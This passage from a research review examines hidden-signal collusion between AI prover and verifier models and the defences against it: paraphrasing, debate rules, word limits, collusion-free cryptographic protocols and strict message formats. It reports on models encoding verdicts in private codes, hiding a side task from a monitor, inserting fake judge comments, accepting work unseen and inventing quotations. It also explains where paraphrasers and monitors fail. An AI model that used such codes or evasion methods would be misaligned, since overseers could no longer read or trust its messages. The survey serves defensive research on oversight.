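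The mild paraphraser reduced the reader's accuracy to chance on only one of the six signals. It left both format signals nearly intact, though these should be the easiest to remove. The aggressive paraphraser disrupted all four format and wording signals but barely affected the two meaning signals. On the second meaning signal, the reader still made no mistakes even though 83% of the word pairs in the rewritten summaries were new.

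Even the successes are less complete than they look. If acceptances and rejections are equally common, the reader with 38% accuracy did worse than chance, and reversing all of its answers would make them right 62% of the time. The summaries therefore still held some information about the decision, which the reader was misreading. Each signal was also a single feature, with no repetition. If five independent features had each been read correctly 74% of the time, as the second format signal was, a majority vote among them would be right 89% of the time.

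The reader could not adapt, either, because it had learned from unparaphrased summaries. A verifier trained with the paraphraser in place would learn from the rewritten messages, and the prover would be rewarded for any signal that got through. Mathew and colleagues reported in *Hidden in Plain Text* (2024) that signals optimised against a paraphraser survived it.

### What the rewriting breaks

To estimate the damage, the researchers had a language model compare 100 summaries per signal with their paraphrases. The mild paraphraser damaged the content of 3% and the aggressive one 16%. The comparison used the same base model as the paraphrasing, so it may have missed the kinds of mistakes that model tends to make.

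Some of the mistakes were serious. Annual expenses of $18,742 became monthly expenses of $18,742. "12 years" in a job became "a decade and a half". Exact figures turned into vague descriptions or disappeared.

These errors also pushed decisions toward acceptance. On 2,000 ordinary summaries with no hidden signal, aggressive paraphrasing lowered a separately trained reader's accuracy only from 69% to 66%. But its accuracy rose from 71% to 74% on applications that should be accepted and fell from 67% to 59% on those that should be rejected. Reasons for rejection tend to be specific, such as high expenses or a negative cash flow, and the paraphrasing blurred specific details. Using such a paraphraser would therefore unintentionally make a verifier more lenient.

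A drop in the verifier's accuracy after paraphrasing is therefore ambiguous, because the paraphrase may have removed a code or a fact. Anwar and colleagues suggest using the steganographic gap, the difference between how useful a message is to the receiver and how useful it is to a reader who doesn't know the code. Lost facts hurt both readers, so their effect should largely cancel out. After aggressive paraphrasing, the gap for the second format signal fell from 34 percentage points to 8, while the gaps for the two signals carried by meaning went from 48 to 42 and from 28 to 30.

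For the wording signals, the gap became negative, at −32 and −21 points, meaning that the trained reader did worse than one that had never encountered the code. It had apparently relied on the code so heavily that it no longer made good use of income and expenses, so it did poorly once the code broke. An overseer who adds a paraphraser to a pair that has already learned to collude should expect a similar result, and would need to retrain the verifier before judging how useful the message is.

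The experiment may understate or overstate how well paraphrasing removes hidden signals. Signals that emerge on their own in training may be fuzzier than planted ones and easier to remove, but they may also combine several features at once. The writer also has more freedom over what to mention in a loan summary than in a mathematical proof, although a proof writer still chooses which approach to try first.

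### Translating a signal instead of erasing it

A paraphraser can narrow the gap between what the receiver learns from a message and what everyone else learns in two ways. It can destroy the code, so that the receiver learns less, or translate it, so that everyone else learns more. The overseer may well prefer translation, because people can then read the signal.

Anwar and colleagues trained a small language model to paraphrase reasoning in their coin-flip task, in which a model uses private codewords for heads and tails. The paraphraser earned reward when the reasoning was about as useful to an outside reader as to the intended receiver. It lost reward whenever its rewriting changed the receiver's answer, so it couldn't succeed by deleting things. They also trained a second paraphraser, which was rewarded for correct answers and for leaving the receiver's answer unchanged, but not for shrinking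 the gap in usefulness. Only the first paraphraser made the reasoning substantially more useful to an outside reader while keeping its value to the receiver, and it nearly eliminated the gap.

A translator of this kind would replace the lone full stop in the punctuation code with something like "positive". The verifier's accuracy would stay the same, and the overseer would see immediately that the message contained a verdict but no reason. When models collude on a verdict, this seems better than scrambling, because a pair whose code has been scrambled can start looking for another code.

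The coin-flip code had only four words, and it is unclear how far the method extends beyond such codes. Training the translator also requires the receiver, a trusted outside reader and a question with known answers. A paraphraser rewarded for making messages useful could also work out the answer and write it in, so the overseer would be reading the paraphraser's reasoning. This is unlikely to matter when the paraphraser sees only the message, but the version that worked best in 2023 also saw the question.

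### Paraphrasing as a test

Paraphrasing can also test whether a hidden signal exists. Most of this work concerns the written reasoning that a language model produces before it answers. The model reads this reasoning as it writes, so it could leave itself signals there that people can't see. Roger and Greenblatt showed that such signals can help a model answer. They fine-tuned a model on answers whose opening sentence secretly recorded the result of an intermediate calculation. On new questions, it was better at giving the answer the user wanted than a model whose opening sentences were random.

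The obvious test for hidden signals is to paraphrase a model's reasoning while the model produces it and check whether the model still gets the right answer. But interrupting the reasoning lowers accuracy even without paraphrasing. Asking Claude 3.7 Sonnet to divide its reasoning into marked blocks lowered its accuracy on maths problems by 7%.

Roger (2025), in *Do reasoning models use their scratch-pad like we do?*, therefore moved the paraphrasing into training. The test works as follows:

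1. Collect reasoning that led to correct answers, here 10,000 maths solutions from an early version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet.
2. Have another model paraphrase it.
3. Take the base model, as it was before it learned to reason through reinforcement learning, and train one copy on the original reasoning and another on the paraphrases.
4. Compare the two copies on new problems.

If the original reasoning relied on a code that the paraphraser destroyed, the second copy should do worse. The two scored almost the same on 1,500 samples, with a margin of error of about one percentage point.

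Roger also offered a rough upper limit on the code's contribution. If paraphrasing broke at least a fifth of the code, then the code contributed at most five times the difference between the two copies, or about 7 percentage points, while having written reasoning at all added more than 50. He noted that this is only a sketch, since a small part of the reasoning might account for most of the benefit.

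The loan experiment shows a weakness in the assumption about a fifth. The assumption is reasonable for a code spread over many features of the text, because the paraphraser is bound to change some of them. But mild paraphrasing had no effect on the first format signal, and multiplying that effect by five still gives zero.

Anthropic repeated the test in February 2026 for Claude Opus 4.6, using 11,000 maths solutions and a newer paraphraser that copied fewer long stretches of the original. The two retrained copies performed very similarly on problems from AIME 2025, a mathematics competition. Anthropic concluded that people can probably understand most of the information the model uses in its maths reasoning. In April 2026, it ran the test again for Claude Mythos Preview, using 9,000 solutions and an internal maths benchmark, and got the same result. Both tests used reasoning produced before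 training ended, because Anthropic expected a code to emerge gradually and most of the reinforcement learning had already happened.

### Why either result can mislead

When the two copies perform equally well, the most likely explanation may be that there was no code. Anwar and colleagues point out two other possibilities. The code may have survived the paraphrasing, so both copies learned it, or neither copy may have learned it because a few thousand examples weren't enough to learn a convention that the original model had acquired over a long period of reinforcement learning.

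A difference between the copies is just as hard to interpret. The paraphraser may have removed a code, dropped a step of the argument, or produced a style that is harder for the base model to imitate. For example, when Roger tried the cruder approach of deleting 20% of the words at random, performance fell badly, and by about the same amount whether or not the text had been paraphrased first.

The first of these worries is the most serious for the Claude results. Anthropic's example of a possible code is a signal in the format of a list, and mild paraphrasing left that type of signal almost untouched in the loan experiment. The failure may not carry over, because that experiment used a different model as paraphraser and instructions based on Anthropic's 2025 version, and the 2026 version rewrites more thoroughly. Planting a few known signals in the maths solutions and checking whether the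 test finds them could settle the question with fairly little work.

Three null results on three generations of models are still some evidence against a strong dependence on wording, which would probably have shown up in at least one of them. They are much weaker evidence about signals in meaning, and they cover only maths. A model could use a code to keep track of something unrelated to the problem, and destroying the code would not change its maths scores.

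A model can also hide information by leaving it out, and paraphrasing can't recover what was never written. Anthropic reports that when researchers told Claude Opus 4.6 to carry out a secret side task without alerting a monitor, its visible reasoning mentioned the task 26% of the time, compared with 74% for its predecessor. Anthropic also warns that although Mythos Preview probably doesn't encode its reasoning, it may not write down everything that would be useful to a monitor.

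Newer models may be harder to paraphrase even if they don't use a code. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that the reasoning of Claude Mythos 5 was somewhat denser than that of earlier models and contained more jargon. A paraphraser that can't interpret a term must either copy it, which preserves any private meaning the term has acquired, or reword it and risk getting the content wrong.

### From one model's reasoning to two models' messages

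In one respect, paraphrasing is easier to apply to a prover and a verifier. A message between them is a finished piece of text, so a paraphraser can rewrite it before delivery without interrupting either model's reasoning. The verifier can also train on paraphrased messages from the start, so the ones it receives later won't differ from its training data.

The reassuring results carry over poorly to collusion between a prover and verifier in most other respects. A code that helps with a hard maths problem has to convey intermediate results, which probably takes many bits, so a paraphraser that removed most of those bits would visibly reduce performance. But a verdict needs only one bit, and the 20 synonym pairs at the start of this section still delivered it 99% of the time after losing four-fifths of their capacity.

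Training also puts more direct pressure on a prover's messages than it put on Opus 4.6's reasoning. Anthropic tried to keep the content of that reasoning from directly influencing rewards during reinforcement learning, and says that a technical error broke this rule in fewer than 0.01% of training episodes. The reasoning was still under indirect pressure, since it had to lead to good answers. When a prover and verifier share a reward, training directly reinforces any pattern in the prover's message that helps the verifier guess the answer.

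The loan experiment is a closer match, because the writer and the reader ran separately and had only the summary in common. However, they were copies of one model trained on both halves of the task, and two different models might find it harder to agree on a signal. Researchers had also planted the signals. The experiment shows that paraphrasing can fail against signals that a pair already shares, but not how often a pair would come to share them.

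An overseer could adapt the retraining test to this setting by training one new verifier on the prover's original messages and another on paraphrases of them. If the first verifier did clearly better, the wording or format might be conveying the verdict. This test would have both problems described above and would again miss a code in the choice of content.

Roger and Greenblatt saw that some of a prover's choices would defeat a weak paraphraser, however careful. If a prover illustrates an idea with an unusual example, a less capable model may suspect that the example carries a hidden signal but be unable to think of a replacement. In computer code, it may not know whether two steps can safely be swapped. They suggested penalising the prover for text that is hard to paraphrase. It would lose reward for picking an obscure example when a standard one exists, or for choosing its own order of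 steps where a convention could fix the order. This approach relies less on the paraphraser and more on rules about what the prover may say.

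## What limits the message in debate and in language-model prover-verifier games?

Debate has had rules about what a prover may say from the start, although their purpose was rarely to prevent private codes. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) tested debate on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Two debaters see the whole image, but the judge sees only the pixels they reveal. Each debater names a digit, and one of them has to lie. They then take turns revealing one non-zero pixel at a time until the judge has four or six. The debater whose digit the judge rates as more likely wins.

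The researchers trained the judge beforehand to recognise digits from the same number of non-zero pixels, picked at random.

| Pixels shown | Judge's accuracy with random pixels | Debate, liar can change its claim | Debate, claims fixed at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

When the liar can change its claim, it wins if the judge's first choice among all ten digits is wrong. When claims are fixed, the judge compares only the two claimed digits, but the liar can still pick whichever of the nine wrong digits works best for that image. Fixing the claims helped more than adding two pixels, partly because comparing two digits is easier than choosing among ten.

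The pixel limit did not rule out a private code, because a choice of three pixels out of 784 can carry up to 26 bits and identifying a digit takes only 3.3. But a code works only if the judge can learn it, and this judge had finished training before the debates began. It was trained on random pixels, similarly to EVAL-X, the evaluator that could barely decode the one-pixel code described earlier. The debaters also can't signal through the order of the pixels or through who chose each one, because the judge receives the pixels as a single picture without that information.

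The opposed rewards also protect against collusion, because the liar could copy any sign of honesty that a judge learned to trust, such as showing the leftmost inked pixel.

The experiment did not test either protection, because the debaters were search programs that tried 10,000 continuations before each move and learned no conventions. Irving and colleagues fixed the judge for a different reason. Training it together with the debaters would have required knowing the right answers during the game, and debate is meant for questions where nobody knows them.

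The rule about non-zero pixels made some honest arguments impossible. Successful lies were concentrated on the digits 8 and 9, and a 5 was particularly easy to pass off as an 8. The researchers think this is because an honest debater could not point to a blank spot where an 8 would have ink.

They also designed a version for people, in which the debaters argue in ordinary language about whether a photo shows a cat or a dog. Each may reveal only one pixel in the whole debate. A debater can still describe any pixel in words, and the opponent can expose a false description by revealing that pixel, so the limit is less restrictive than it seems. The researchers played this version only informally.

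### Checked quotations and word limits

Text debates often combine free argument with a small amount of evidence that the judge can trust. In one common set-up, the debaters have read a story of 5,000 to 8,000 words that the judge has not. *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, explains that certified quotations from the story give the judge some ground truth. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) also used quotations and let the judge interact with the debaters. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes the arguments in such studies, including Khan and colleagues (2024), as mainly verified quotes.

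Checking a quotation prevents a debater from inventing evidence, but the debater still chooses what to quote. If a story has 400 sentences, the choice of which three to quote can carry 23 bits.

Word limits and fixed turns are common too. The prompt in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) sets a word limit and three rounds, and asks debaters not to end with a summary because more rounds will follow. Length may affect how well debate works. According to *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), the 2023 study gave longer debates as one reason it found a benefit from debate when earlier work had not. But judges in the 2023 study could also ask questions and had no access to the story, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of length.

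Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) varied the word limit in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. They trained a language model at Google DeepMind to play two roles, a generator that solves a maths problem and a critic that argues the solution is wrong. A weaker, frozen judge votes eight times. The generator's reward is its share of the votes, and the critic gets the rest. The judge doesn't see the correct answers, and training doesn't use them.

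In early runs without a word limit, the critic began writing much longer messages and won almost every debate, because the judge was biased towards long texts. The researchers then penalised critiques that exceeded 50, 100 or 150 words. Training and peak accuracy were similar under all three limits, although at 150 words the critic became more aggressive and occasionally dominated. The researchers ran each limit only once, so they could have missed small differences.

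These limits balanced the game, but even the 50-word limit was far too loose to prevent a message from encoding the verdict. The generator's solution had no word limit. The limits could also keep a critic from explaining a subtle error in enough detail.

With the critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without one and 77.3% for a model trained directly on the right answers. The critic's larger benefit was keeping the judge's verdicts reliable for much longer. Without a critic, the generator learned to insert comments that looked as if they came from the judge or the critic, and was doing so about 90% of the time when training was 30% complete. A prover can therefore learn to manipulate a frozen judge even though the judge can't learn a new code.

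The researchers also limited the generator's solutions to short numbered steps, without a critic. Accuracy peaked lower than in ordinary training and later fell faster.

Checking quotations might have helped in another of their tests, which used a weaker judge. The critic in that test routinely made up direct quotes, which a simple program could have checked against the solution. Adding a round in which the generator replied to the critic made the weak judge more reliable.

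Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, found no measurable change when they removed such replies, but they did not train their debaters. In three of their five pairs of models, debate gave more accurate verdicts than letting the proposer defend its answer alone. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge at recognising wrong answers, and once a critic had spoken, the judge checked the answer less often and treated the critic's disagreement as testimony to be summarised. Such a judge can reach a verdict without reasons even when there is no private code, because it can accept a verdict that the critic states openly.

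### When a limit keeps the evidence out

A message limit can cause a verifier to stop checking. *PROVE* (Luo, Fu and colleagues, 2026) studied two AI agents that each solve a task and then judge the other's work, over ten episodes. An agent may accept the other's work only after receiving its complete work log. The logs typically run to 3,000 characters or more, but the agents can exchange only five messages of 200 characters each. The complete log therefore never arrives, and the agents must reject each other's work every time.

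However, the other agent's work is correct in 87% of episodes, and each agent learns afterwards whether its verdict matched the truth. A correct verdict earns 10 points, so accepting the work unseen earns 8.7 on average, while following the rule earns 1.3. The agents began accepting each other's work unseen, and both did so in 65% of episodes.

Luo and colleagues call this collusion, but it differs from a private code because the agents can do it without exchanging information. The untrained agents still colluded in at least 40% of episodes when the message limit was halved or doubled. Even the doubled limit allows only about 2,000 characters, too few for a typical log.

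Changing the reward worked much better. The researchers penalized the agents during training for accepting work without the log, even when the work was correct. Rejecting work without the log earned zero, and a correct verdict based on the full log earned a positive reward. A program compared the messages with the log's original text to check whether the log had arrived. Collusion fell to 1% of episodes, with no detectable change in how well the agents did their own tasks.

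### Training the judge as well

Most of the protection in these debates comes from keeping the judge frozen, but some researchers train it. Kirchner and colleagues report that Radhakrishnan (2023) trained both debaters and judges, which made the debaters more convincing and the judges more accurate. Kenton and colleagues mention a 2025 study by Lang and colleagues that trained a weak supervisor on data generated by strong debaters. Hammond and Adam-Day trained the debaters and the judge in the same experiment.

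Training the judge increases the risk of a private code. If honest debaters quoted the beginning of a story more often than liars do, a trained judge could learn to count those quotes instead of weighing their content. The opposed rewards remove such a cue only if the liar keeps training against the current judge and can copy the cue.

### Helpful and sneaky provers

Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI measured a cue of this kind in a prover-verifier game. One language model writes solutions to school maths problems in two roles. The helpful prover earns reward for correct solutions that convince the verifier, and the sneaky prover earns it for incorrect solutions that convince the verifier. The verifier, a much smaller model, estimates whether each solution is correct. In the main experiment, it was trained with about a thousandth of the prover's computing power.

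In each round, the researchers train a fresh verifier on solutions from the original prover and from all earlier rounds, labelled as correct or incorrect. They then train the prover against that verifier on different problems. The game follows the one by Anil and colleagues, but the message is a full written solution, and the researchers imposed no structure on it.

Since helpful solutions are mostly correct and sneaky ones mostly incorrect, a verifier could score well by recognising which role wrote a solution, without checking any maths. To see how easy this was, the researchers trained a very small model to tell the roles apart. Its score was the chance that it ranked a random solution from one role above a random solution from the other, so 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect separation. The score was close to 1 by the end of the first round but stayed close to 0.5 in the last round.

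This improvement depended on the details of the reward. In the main version, any solution that the verifier scored as less convincing than average received a fixed penalty, so the sneaky prover had to look convincing before it could gain anything from being wrong. Another version gave priority to whether the answer was right or wrong, as the prover's role required. In that version, the two roles stayed easy to tell apart throughout training, and the verifier did not become consistently harder to fool. The researchers suspect that the roles quickly settled into distinct styles, which the verifier could use as a shortcut.

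This is the closest any of these studies came to testing for a hidden signal. A score of 0.5 means that a very small model detected no obvious difference in style, but the verifier was larger and might have detected a subtler one. The test also covers only cues about who wrote the solution, so it would miss a helpful prover that presented real evidence in a private notation.

Human checks provide some evidence on that point. Seventy-five raters had 45 seconds to decide whether a solution was correct. Over the rounds, they became faster and more accurate at judging the helpful prover's solutions. When the researchers instead trained a prover only for correct answers, its solutions became largely unintelligible and the raters did worse. A prover using a private notation would be unlikely to help people, although the test does not show that the raters and the verifier judged solutions for the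 same reasons.

People also became worse at spotting the sneaky prover's errors. This result comes from a pilot study with only ten raters, who saw the rounds in order over a month, so practice or tiredness may have affected it.

*Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) reports that the prover trained to write readable solutions reached about 60% accuracy, compared with 80% for one trained only on correct answers. When the verifier was ten times smaller, training became unstable and the solutions degenerated. When the verifier was as large as the prover, it did not become harder to fool, and the solutions were hard to read.

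### Rewriting a fixed solution

Kim and Lee try to avoid the loss of accuracy by separating the two jobs. They first train a solver to get the right answer, then freeze it. A second model, the translator, rewrites the solver's solution so that a small verifier can check it. The faithful translator must keep the solver's final answer, while a sneaky translator argues for a wrong one. (The sneaky translator receives the right answer so that it knows what to avoid.)

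| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Before training | 9.6% |
| Solver | 57.0% |
| Solver with translator | 56.9% |
| Ordinary prover-verifier game | 22.3% |

The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, so translation lost almost no accuracy. Another possible reason the ordinary game did so badly is that its prover could not reason before writing the solution. The translations became shorter and more structured, but the researchers did not test them on people.

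Fixing the solution does little to limit what the translator can signal. The translator only has to keep the final answer, which removes at most 6.6 bits of choice if a problem has 100 plausible answers. It can still choose the wording, the steps and their order in up to 2,048 tokens, which can carry about 32,000 bits with a vocabulary of 50,000. It could also replace the solver's argument with a different one that leads to the same answer.

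The frozen solver never trains on the verifier's response, so it cannot learn a code with the verifier. Its solution also gives an overseer an original to compare with the translation. A stricter rule could require each translated step to match one of the solver's steps, but neither the training reward nor the theorem behind the game requires this.

### More rounds and more provers

Hammond and Adam-Day compare protocols that differ mainly in who may speak and how often. None of the protocols fixes a particular message space.

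| Protocol | Provers | Verifiers | Rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game of Anil and colleagues | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Merlin-Arthur game | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Debate | 2 | 1 | Several |
| Neural interactive proof | 1 | 1 | Several |
| Neural interactive proof with two provers | 2 | 1 | Several |
| Zero-knowledge versions of the last two | 1 or 2 | 3 | Several |

In a neural interactive proof, the verifier can ask questions, which helped it decide whether two small graphs were the same apart from their labels. It could pick a point in one graph and ask the prover for the matching point in the other. With one prover and several rounds, the verifier learned to recognise valid cases almost perfectly. The game of Anil and colleagues, debate, and the two-prover version of the neural interactive proof brought no improvement. The verifier cannot ask anything in Anil and colleagues' game, and the two-prover version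 is harder to learn.

The second task was to decide whether a computer program met its specification. Half the programs contained a subtle bug, typically a change of about seven characters. The provers were copies of GPT-4o, and the verifiers were copies of the smaller GPT-4o-mini. The researchers trained both over eight rounds. All the protocols they tested did somewhat better than a verifier trained alone. The two kinds of neural interactive proof improved accuracy the most, by around 11%.

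Debate suffered because the training data included only conversations where the verifier had guessed correctly. The verifier rarely accepted programs at first, and this selection made it accept them even less often. Replacing some of its guesses with the true label during training helped, especially in debate, where far fewer programs fooled the verifier every time. Selecting for correct guesses could also reinforce a private code, because it would keep conversations where a hidden cue gave away the answer as well as those with a real argument. The researchers did not test for this.

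Their zero-knowledge protocols come closest to restricting what a message can convey. They add a simulator, a weaker model that receives the problem and the right answer and tries to imitate the conversation between prover and verifier. The prover earns extra reward when the imitation is good, while an additional verifier tries to draw out conversations that the simulator can't imitate. If the simulator succeeds, the messages contain only what a weak model could have produced from the problem and its answer. In the graph task, increasing the weight of this reward generally made the real and simulated conversations more similar.

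This could help against a prover that secretly sends information unrelated to the task, such as an encryption key, because the simulator wouldn't have the key. But it doesn't stop a prover from sending the verdict in code. In the punctuation example, a simulator given the information that a review is positive can add the full stop itself and imitate the prover perfectly. The verifier's own questions and checks must protect against empty verdicts.

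### What did the work instead of message limits

No study of debate or of language-model prover-verifier games appears to vary a message limit and then test for a private code. The word limits used by Kenton and colleagues stopped a critic from winning through length alone, and the limits in *PROVE* kept evidence from reaching the verifier. The reliable verdicts in these experiments came mostly from other safeguards.

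Labels are the weakest of these against collusion. They discourage a verifier from accepting persuasive but wrong solutions, but they don't discourage it from using a code that gives the right verdict.

A sneaky prover or an opposing debater discourages such codes, but the details of its reward matter. The experiment with the two reward versions suggests that the reward must prioritise being convincing, or the opponent may develop a recognisable style that the verifier can use as an easy cue.

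Freezing the judge also prevents training from correcting its biases, which is why the critic could win with long messages until the researchers capped their length. Training a fresh verifier each round, as Kirchner and colleagues did, is a compromise. The new verifier does not inherit the previous one's learned behavior, and it learns from earlier attempts to fool its predecessors. But it also learns from the helpful prover's earlier solutions, so a convention that appears in enough of them can still pass from one round to the next.

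## Can a protocol leave the sender no free choice of message?

Every restriction described so far leaves the prover some choice among acceptable messages, and a choice between two messages is enough to send a verdict. Cryptographers have tried to remove this choice entirely, because players in an online card game could use it to cheat.

Suppose poker players run a cryptographic program instead of trusting a dealer. The program encrypts each hand, and secure encryption needs random numbers. Two cheats could pick numbers that look random but encode their cards, and the other players could not detect it. Lepinski, Micali and shelat (2005) showed in *Collusion-Free Protocols* that a protocol can still prevent such signals.

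### One valid message at each step

In their protocol, the players generate all the random numbers they will need during a setup phase, before anyone receives a card, and commit to them. (A commitment hides a value and prevents the sender from changing it later.) Cheats can still pass hidden messages during setup, but they have no cards to describe yet. Once the game begins, each player's program must compute its messages from the committed numbers and prove that it has done so. Only one message passes this check for any given move, and the honest players stop the game if they receive anything else.

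Ordinary zero-knowledge proofs need fresh randomness, which would reopen the channel, so the protocol uses a kind with only one valid proof for each statement. These proofs stay secret only if no accomplice knows the prover's key. At the end of setup, the players therefore exchange random strings in physical envelopes, and each player's key depends on the strings from all the others. If at least one player is honest, an accomplice can't predict a cheating player's key.

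Lepinski and colleagues use a three-player game to show what collusion remains possible. Player 1 sees three cards, each red or black, and publicly guesses the colour of the first. Player 2 then guesses the second and player 3 the third. If players 1 and 2 could hide one bit in their encrypted messages, both would always be right. Under the collusion-free protocol, player 1 can name the first card correctly, but then player 2 is right only half the time. If player 1 instead gives the second card's colour as its guess, player 2 can always be right, but player 1 is right only half the time. The protocol allows this because the guess is a legal move in the game.

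In poker, a player who publicly chooses which of five cards to replace has 32 options, so that move can carry up to five bits.

The guarantee also assumes that the players have no other way to communicate, such as winks, coughs or the timing of messages. Lepinski and colleagues proved that some games have no collusion-free protocol if all communication is public, which is why their protocol needs envelopes. Collusion-free protocols also don't exist for some games with secret moves, or for some games of unlimited length, where cheats can use legal moves to share their keys bit by bit.

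### A mediator that adds randomness

*Collusion-Free Protocols in the Mediated Model* (Alwen, shelat and Visconti, 2008) replaces the envelopes with a mediator that carries every message and adds its own randomness.

Suppose a bidder in an auction commits to a bid of $500. The commitment is a string computed from the bid and a random number, and the bidder could try different numbers until the string begins with a digit that means something to an accomplice. The mediator therefore seals the string inside a second commitment, made with its own random number, and sends that instead. To open the bid, the bidder gives the mediator the bid and the first random number. The mediator passes on the bid but not the random number, and adds a zero-knowledge proof that the outer commitment contains a commitment to $500. The receiver therefore gets nothing that the bidder could choose except the bid.

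The verifier can also send signals to the prover. In one standard proof, the prover shows that it can colour the points of a graph with three colours so that no two linked points match. The verifier picks a link to check, and its choice could carry a message. The mediator secretly shuffles the links, so the prover can't tell which one the verifier picked.

A dishonest mediator could carry messages between cheating players, but in the stronger versions of these protocols it could not falsify the results or expose an honest player's secrets. The players therefore have to trust it only to prevent collusion. A player can also signal by quitting, and choosing which of 16 rounds to quit in can convey four bits. Alwen and colleagues account for this leak in their definition of security instead of removing it.

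A sender can also signal through the moves the rules allow. During earlier US radio spectrum auctions, bidders found ways to signal to each other despite rules against explicit collusion.

### Proofs with a single valid transcript

The protocol in *Steganography-Free Zero-Knowledge* (Abdolmaleki, Fleischhacker and colleagues, 2022) needs neither envelopes nor a mediator. Its observer can read the conversation but can't change it. During setup, before the prover knows which claim it must prove, the prover and verifier each publish one message. These messages fix the randomness for the conversation that follows.

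The researchers define success through a game. After setup, the sender receives a random bit. The sender and receiver then run the protocol and may break its rules in any way. They win if the receiver names the bit and the observer accepts the conversation. The protocol is steganography-free if no efficient pair can win with a probability noticeably above one half, which is what guessing would achieve. A verdict code needs this standard because it rules out a leak of even one bit. The observer must also accept honest conversations, because otherwise a protocol could meet the definition with an observer that rejects everything.

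Abdolmaleki and colleagues built such proofs, under standard cryptographic assumptions, for every claim in NP that has exactly one witness. A witness is the information that proves the claim, such as the solution to a sudoku puzzle. If the puzzle had four solutions, the prover could base its proof on any of them, and the choice could carry two bits.

At least one party must also follow the rules during setup. Abdolmaleki and colleagues proved that if the guarantees had to hold even when both cheat, such proofs would exist only for problems that a computer can already solve efficiently using random numbers. The prover could then play both parts and send the whole conversation as a single convincing proof. But zero-knowledge requires that a program without the witness can imitate the proof of any true claim. Anyone could therefore test a claim without the prover by running that program and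 checking its output as the observer would. The observer would accept the imitation if the claim was true and reject it if the claim was false.

A prover and verifier that have trained together should therefore not control the setup. Ordinary trusted software could choose the random numbers for at least one of them.

### What neural networks would need

These protocols all need a precise rule for which messages are valid. Such a rule exists for encrypted cards but not for explanations of why a review is positive.

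One substitute is to use the model itself as the rule. If its weights, input and random seed are fixed, it should always write the same text, so a trusted server can rerun it and compare. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, designed such a check to stop a hacked server from hiding stolen data in a model's answers. They estimate that it would slow the theft at least 200-fold for a model with 30 billion parameters. Even a channel slowed this much could still carry a one-bit verdict.

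Reruns do not match exactly, because computers round numbers and the order of additions depends on server load. Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, replayed 250 honest responses from each of four models. Only 0.4% to 1.75% of tokens differed, but between 41% and 87% of responses contained at least one difference. A checker that rejected every mismatch would therefore reject many honest messages, while tolerating mismatches would leave the sender some choice of message.

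A bigger problem is that a rerun shows only that the model wrote the message. A prover that has learned to show a full stop for every positive review will do the same when rerun on the trusted server, so its message will pass. Rinberg and colleagues note that their scheme offers no defence when the leak is part of the model's intended behaviour. A zero-knowledge proof that the model ran correctly would have the same limitation, and for models the size of LLaMA-2, such a proof takes hundreds to thousands of seconds per token. Preventing a learned code requires a rule for valid messages that comes from outside the pair's training.

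A mediator would need to know which changes to a message preserve its meaning. It can re-randomize a cryptographic commitment with any new random number without changing the committed value. Prose has no such rule, so paraphrasers are imperfect mediators.

Some tasks have a canonical form that the verifier can easily check. Suppose the prover claims that 91 is not a prime number. It could send 7 or 13 as a factor, and the choice would carry one bit. If it must list all the prime factors in ascending order, only "7, 13" passes. For a timetable without clashes, the protocol could require the valid timetable that comes first in alphabetical order. But the verifier would then need evidence that no earlier timetable works, which is generally much harder to check than whether a given timetable has clashes. Requiring a canonical form can therefore remove the easy check that made the prover useful.

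### A strict format for language-model agents

Tailor's protocol applies these ideas to messages between language-model agents. It adds further checks to the fixed format described earlier:

1. The agent submits a structured message with separate fields for its text, metadata, tool requests, timing and any outside actions.
2. A small program puts the fields in a fixed order and allows only listed names, so "notify" can't stand in for "report".
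3. Where several plans are equally good, a random number from a public source picks one. The agent can't keep drawing new numbers until it gets the plan it wants.
4. The program checks that the message follows the current policy, uses the right public number and links to the messages already accepted. It also checks a cryptographic proof or hardware certificate that ties these parts together.
5. If any check fails, the program rejects the message before it can affect the next step.

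The tie-break removes the agent's choice only if someone else decides which plans are acceptable, because an agent that lists the acceptable plans itself could leave some out to change which one the tie-break selects.

Tailor proved that the total leak is at most the information carried by the choice of content plus any leak through channels the checks don't fully close, such as timing. The operator has to estimate the leak through those channels, so the guarantee depends on the accuracy of the estimates. *An Application-Layer Multi-Modal Covert-Channel Reference Monitor for LLM Agent Egress* (Metere, 2026) describes a related filter for agents' text, images and audio, and measures the remaining capacity by trying to send hidden bits through the filter.

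### What the tests found

Tailor measured leakage by training a decoder to guess a hidden value from the accepted messages. The decoder's advantage is its accuracy minus the best accuracy possible without the messages. In strict tests on synthetic tasks with deterministic controls, the largest advantage was 0.0000 and the estimated mutual information was at most 0.0636 bits. These figures are compatible because a message can shift the odds slightly without changing the best guess, and mutual information estimates from limited samples are often a little above zero even when nothing leaks.

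In an ablation that added the protocol's parts in stages, leakage fell at each stage. Fixing the format helped early on, but leakage then levelled off above the full protocol's level.

Tailor also compared simpler controls, using small open-weight language models.

| Control | Decoder advantage | Tasks completed exactly |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.315 | 62.5% |
| Auditing without blocking | 0.315 | 62.5% |
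| Paraphrasing | 0.241 | 59.7% |
| Sanitising | 0.181 | 74.8% |
| Overseer that blocks messages by fixed rules | 0.000 | 68.8% |
| Fixed format only | 0.000 | 83.3% |

A fixed format alone reduced the measured advantage to zero and had the highest success rate, so this comparison gives no evidence that the cryptographic proofs add protection. They might still help against an agent that lies about having followed the rules. Paraphrasing removed less than a quarter of the advantage.

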